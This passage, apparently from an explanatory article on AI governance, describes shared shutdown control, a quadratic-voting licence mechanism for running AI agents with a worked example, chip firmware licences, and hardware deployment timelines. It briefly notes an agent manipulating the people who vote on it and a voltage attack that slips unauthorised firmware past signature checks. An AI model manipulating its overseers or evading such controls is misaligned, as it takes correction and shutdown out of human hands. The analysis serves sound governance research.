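The idea of trading control is older than these chip designs. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) imagined two organisations, the Alpha Institute and the Beta Institute. Alpha worries about the risks Beta might take with a new AI technology, so it gives Beta some control over Alpha's use of it in exchange for similar control over Beta's. The simplest mechanism in the paper is a program that runs only after several users enter their passwords. The partners could also divide a system's physical components between them, in case hackers got past the passwords.

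Passwords can determine who must agree to start a program, but not who can stop it. Critch and Krueger thought some systems might need every stakeholder's agreement for a shutdown, while others might let any stakeholder order one. They warned that if stakeholders often disagreed about whether a system was working properly, they might stop it so often that it was not worth sharing. If society depended on the system, anyone who gained control of the shutdown could also use it for blackmail. They saw this danger as a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm. They would also give shutdown control only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and would probably make it revocable. However, whoever could revoke it could use that power to remove an inconvenient veto.

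Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, set separate thresholds for starting an AI agent and keeping it running. In their model, people whom the agent affects contribute units of a special currency for or against it. To measure support and opposition, the mechanism adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the sum, which makes many small contributions count for more than a single contribution equal to their total. The agent can start if support exceeds opposition by a set margin. It can keep running as long as the difference stays above a second margin, which is no higher than the first. Otherwise it loses its licence to use computing power. It must also have a minimum level of support and meet safety limits that no amount of support can override.

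In one example, five supporters contribute 4 units each, which gives support of 100, and one objector contributes 36, which gives opposition of 36. The agent needs a difference of 50 to start and 30 to continue, so it starts with a difference of 64. A second objector then contributes 4 units, which raises the opposition to 64 and reduces the difference to 36. That is enough for the agent to keep running but not to start. If a third objector also contributes 4, the opposition reaches 100, the difference falls to 0, and the agent stops.

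Chandra and colleagues describe the gap between the margins as favouring safety. It prevents the agent from switching on and off with every small change of opinion, but it also lets the agent keep running on support too weak to start it. Requiring the higher margin both to start the agent and to keep it running would be more cautious. The chip proposal has a similar gap, since changing the rules requires every approver's signature but extending them can require fewer. In both designs, everything stops if support falls below the lower requirement.

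The model does not cover the dangers that most concern Aarne and Petrie. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm because they think a market is inappropriate for it. They also have no solution yet for an agent that manipulates the people who vote on it. Their mechanism exists only as a formal model.

### What engineers have built

Some of the components already exist, though none of them gives a foreign government a veto. Certain processors can encrypt the data they are working on and provide evidence of what software they are running. Researchers have used such features to prototype a test that hides the questions from the developer and the model from the tester. Before starting, many devices also check that the manufacturer has signed their firmware, the low-level code that operates them.

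An earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), would use a firmware update to add expiring licences to chips, with a single authority in charge. In their companion engineering study, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) count firmware among the faster options. They warn that an attacker can sometimes get unauthorised firmware past the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at exactly the right moment.

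Purpose-built hardware would be more secure but slower to arrive. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but by that estimate a manufacturer that started when they wrote, in April 2025, would not displace the old chips until about the end of 2028 at the earliest. Fitting the processor to existing chips could be quicker, but attackers might then be able to disconnect it more easily.

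These obstacles remained a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review of 20 mechanisms, lists flexible guarantees, hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licences as still needing research and development. Most of the mechanisms it rates as highly feasible only monitor chips or help officials enforce rules administratively.

Even if the technology were finished, it would not bind a state forever. Older chips would remain outside the system, and a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing unrestricted ones. The other approvers might notice, but they could not prevent this by withholding their signatures.
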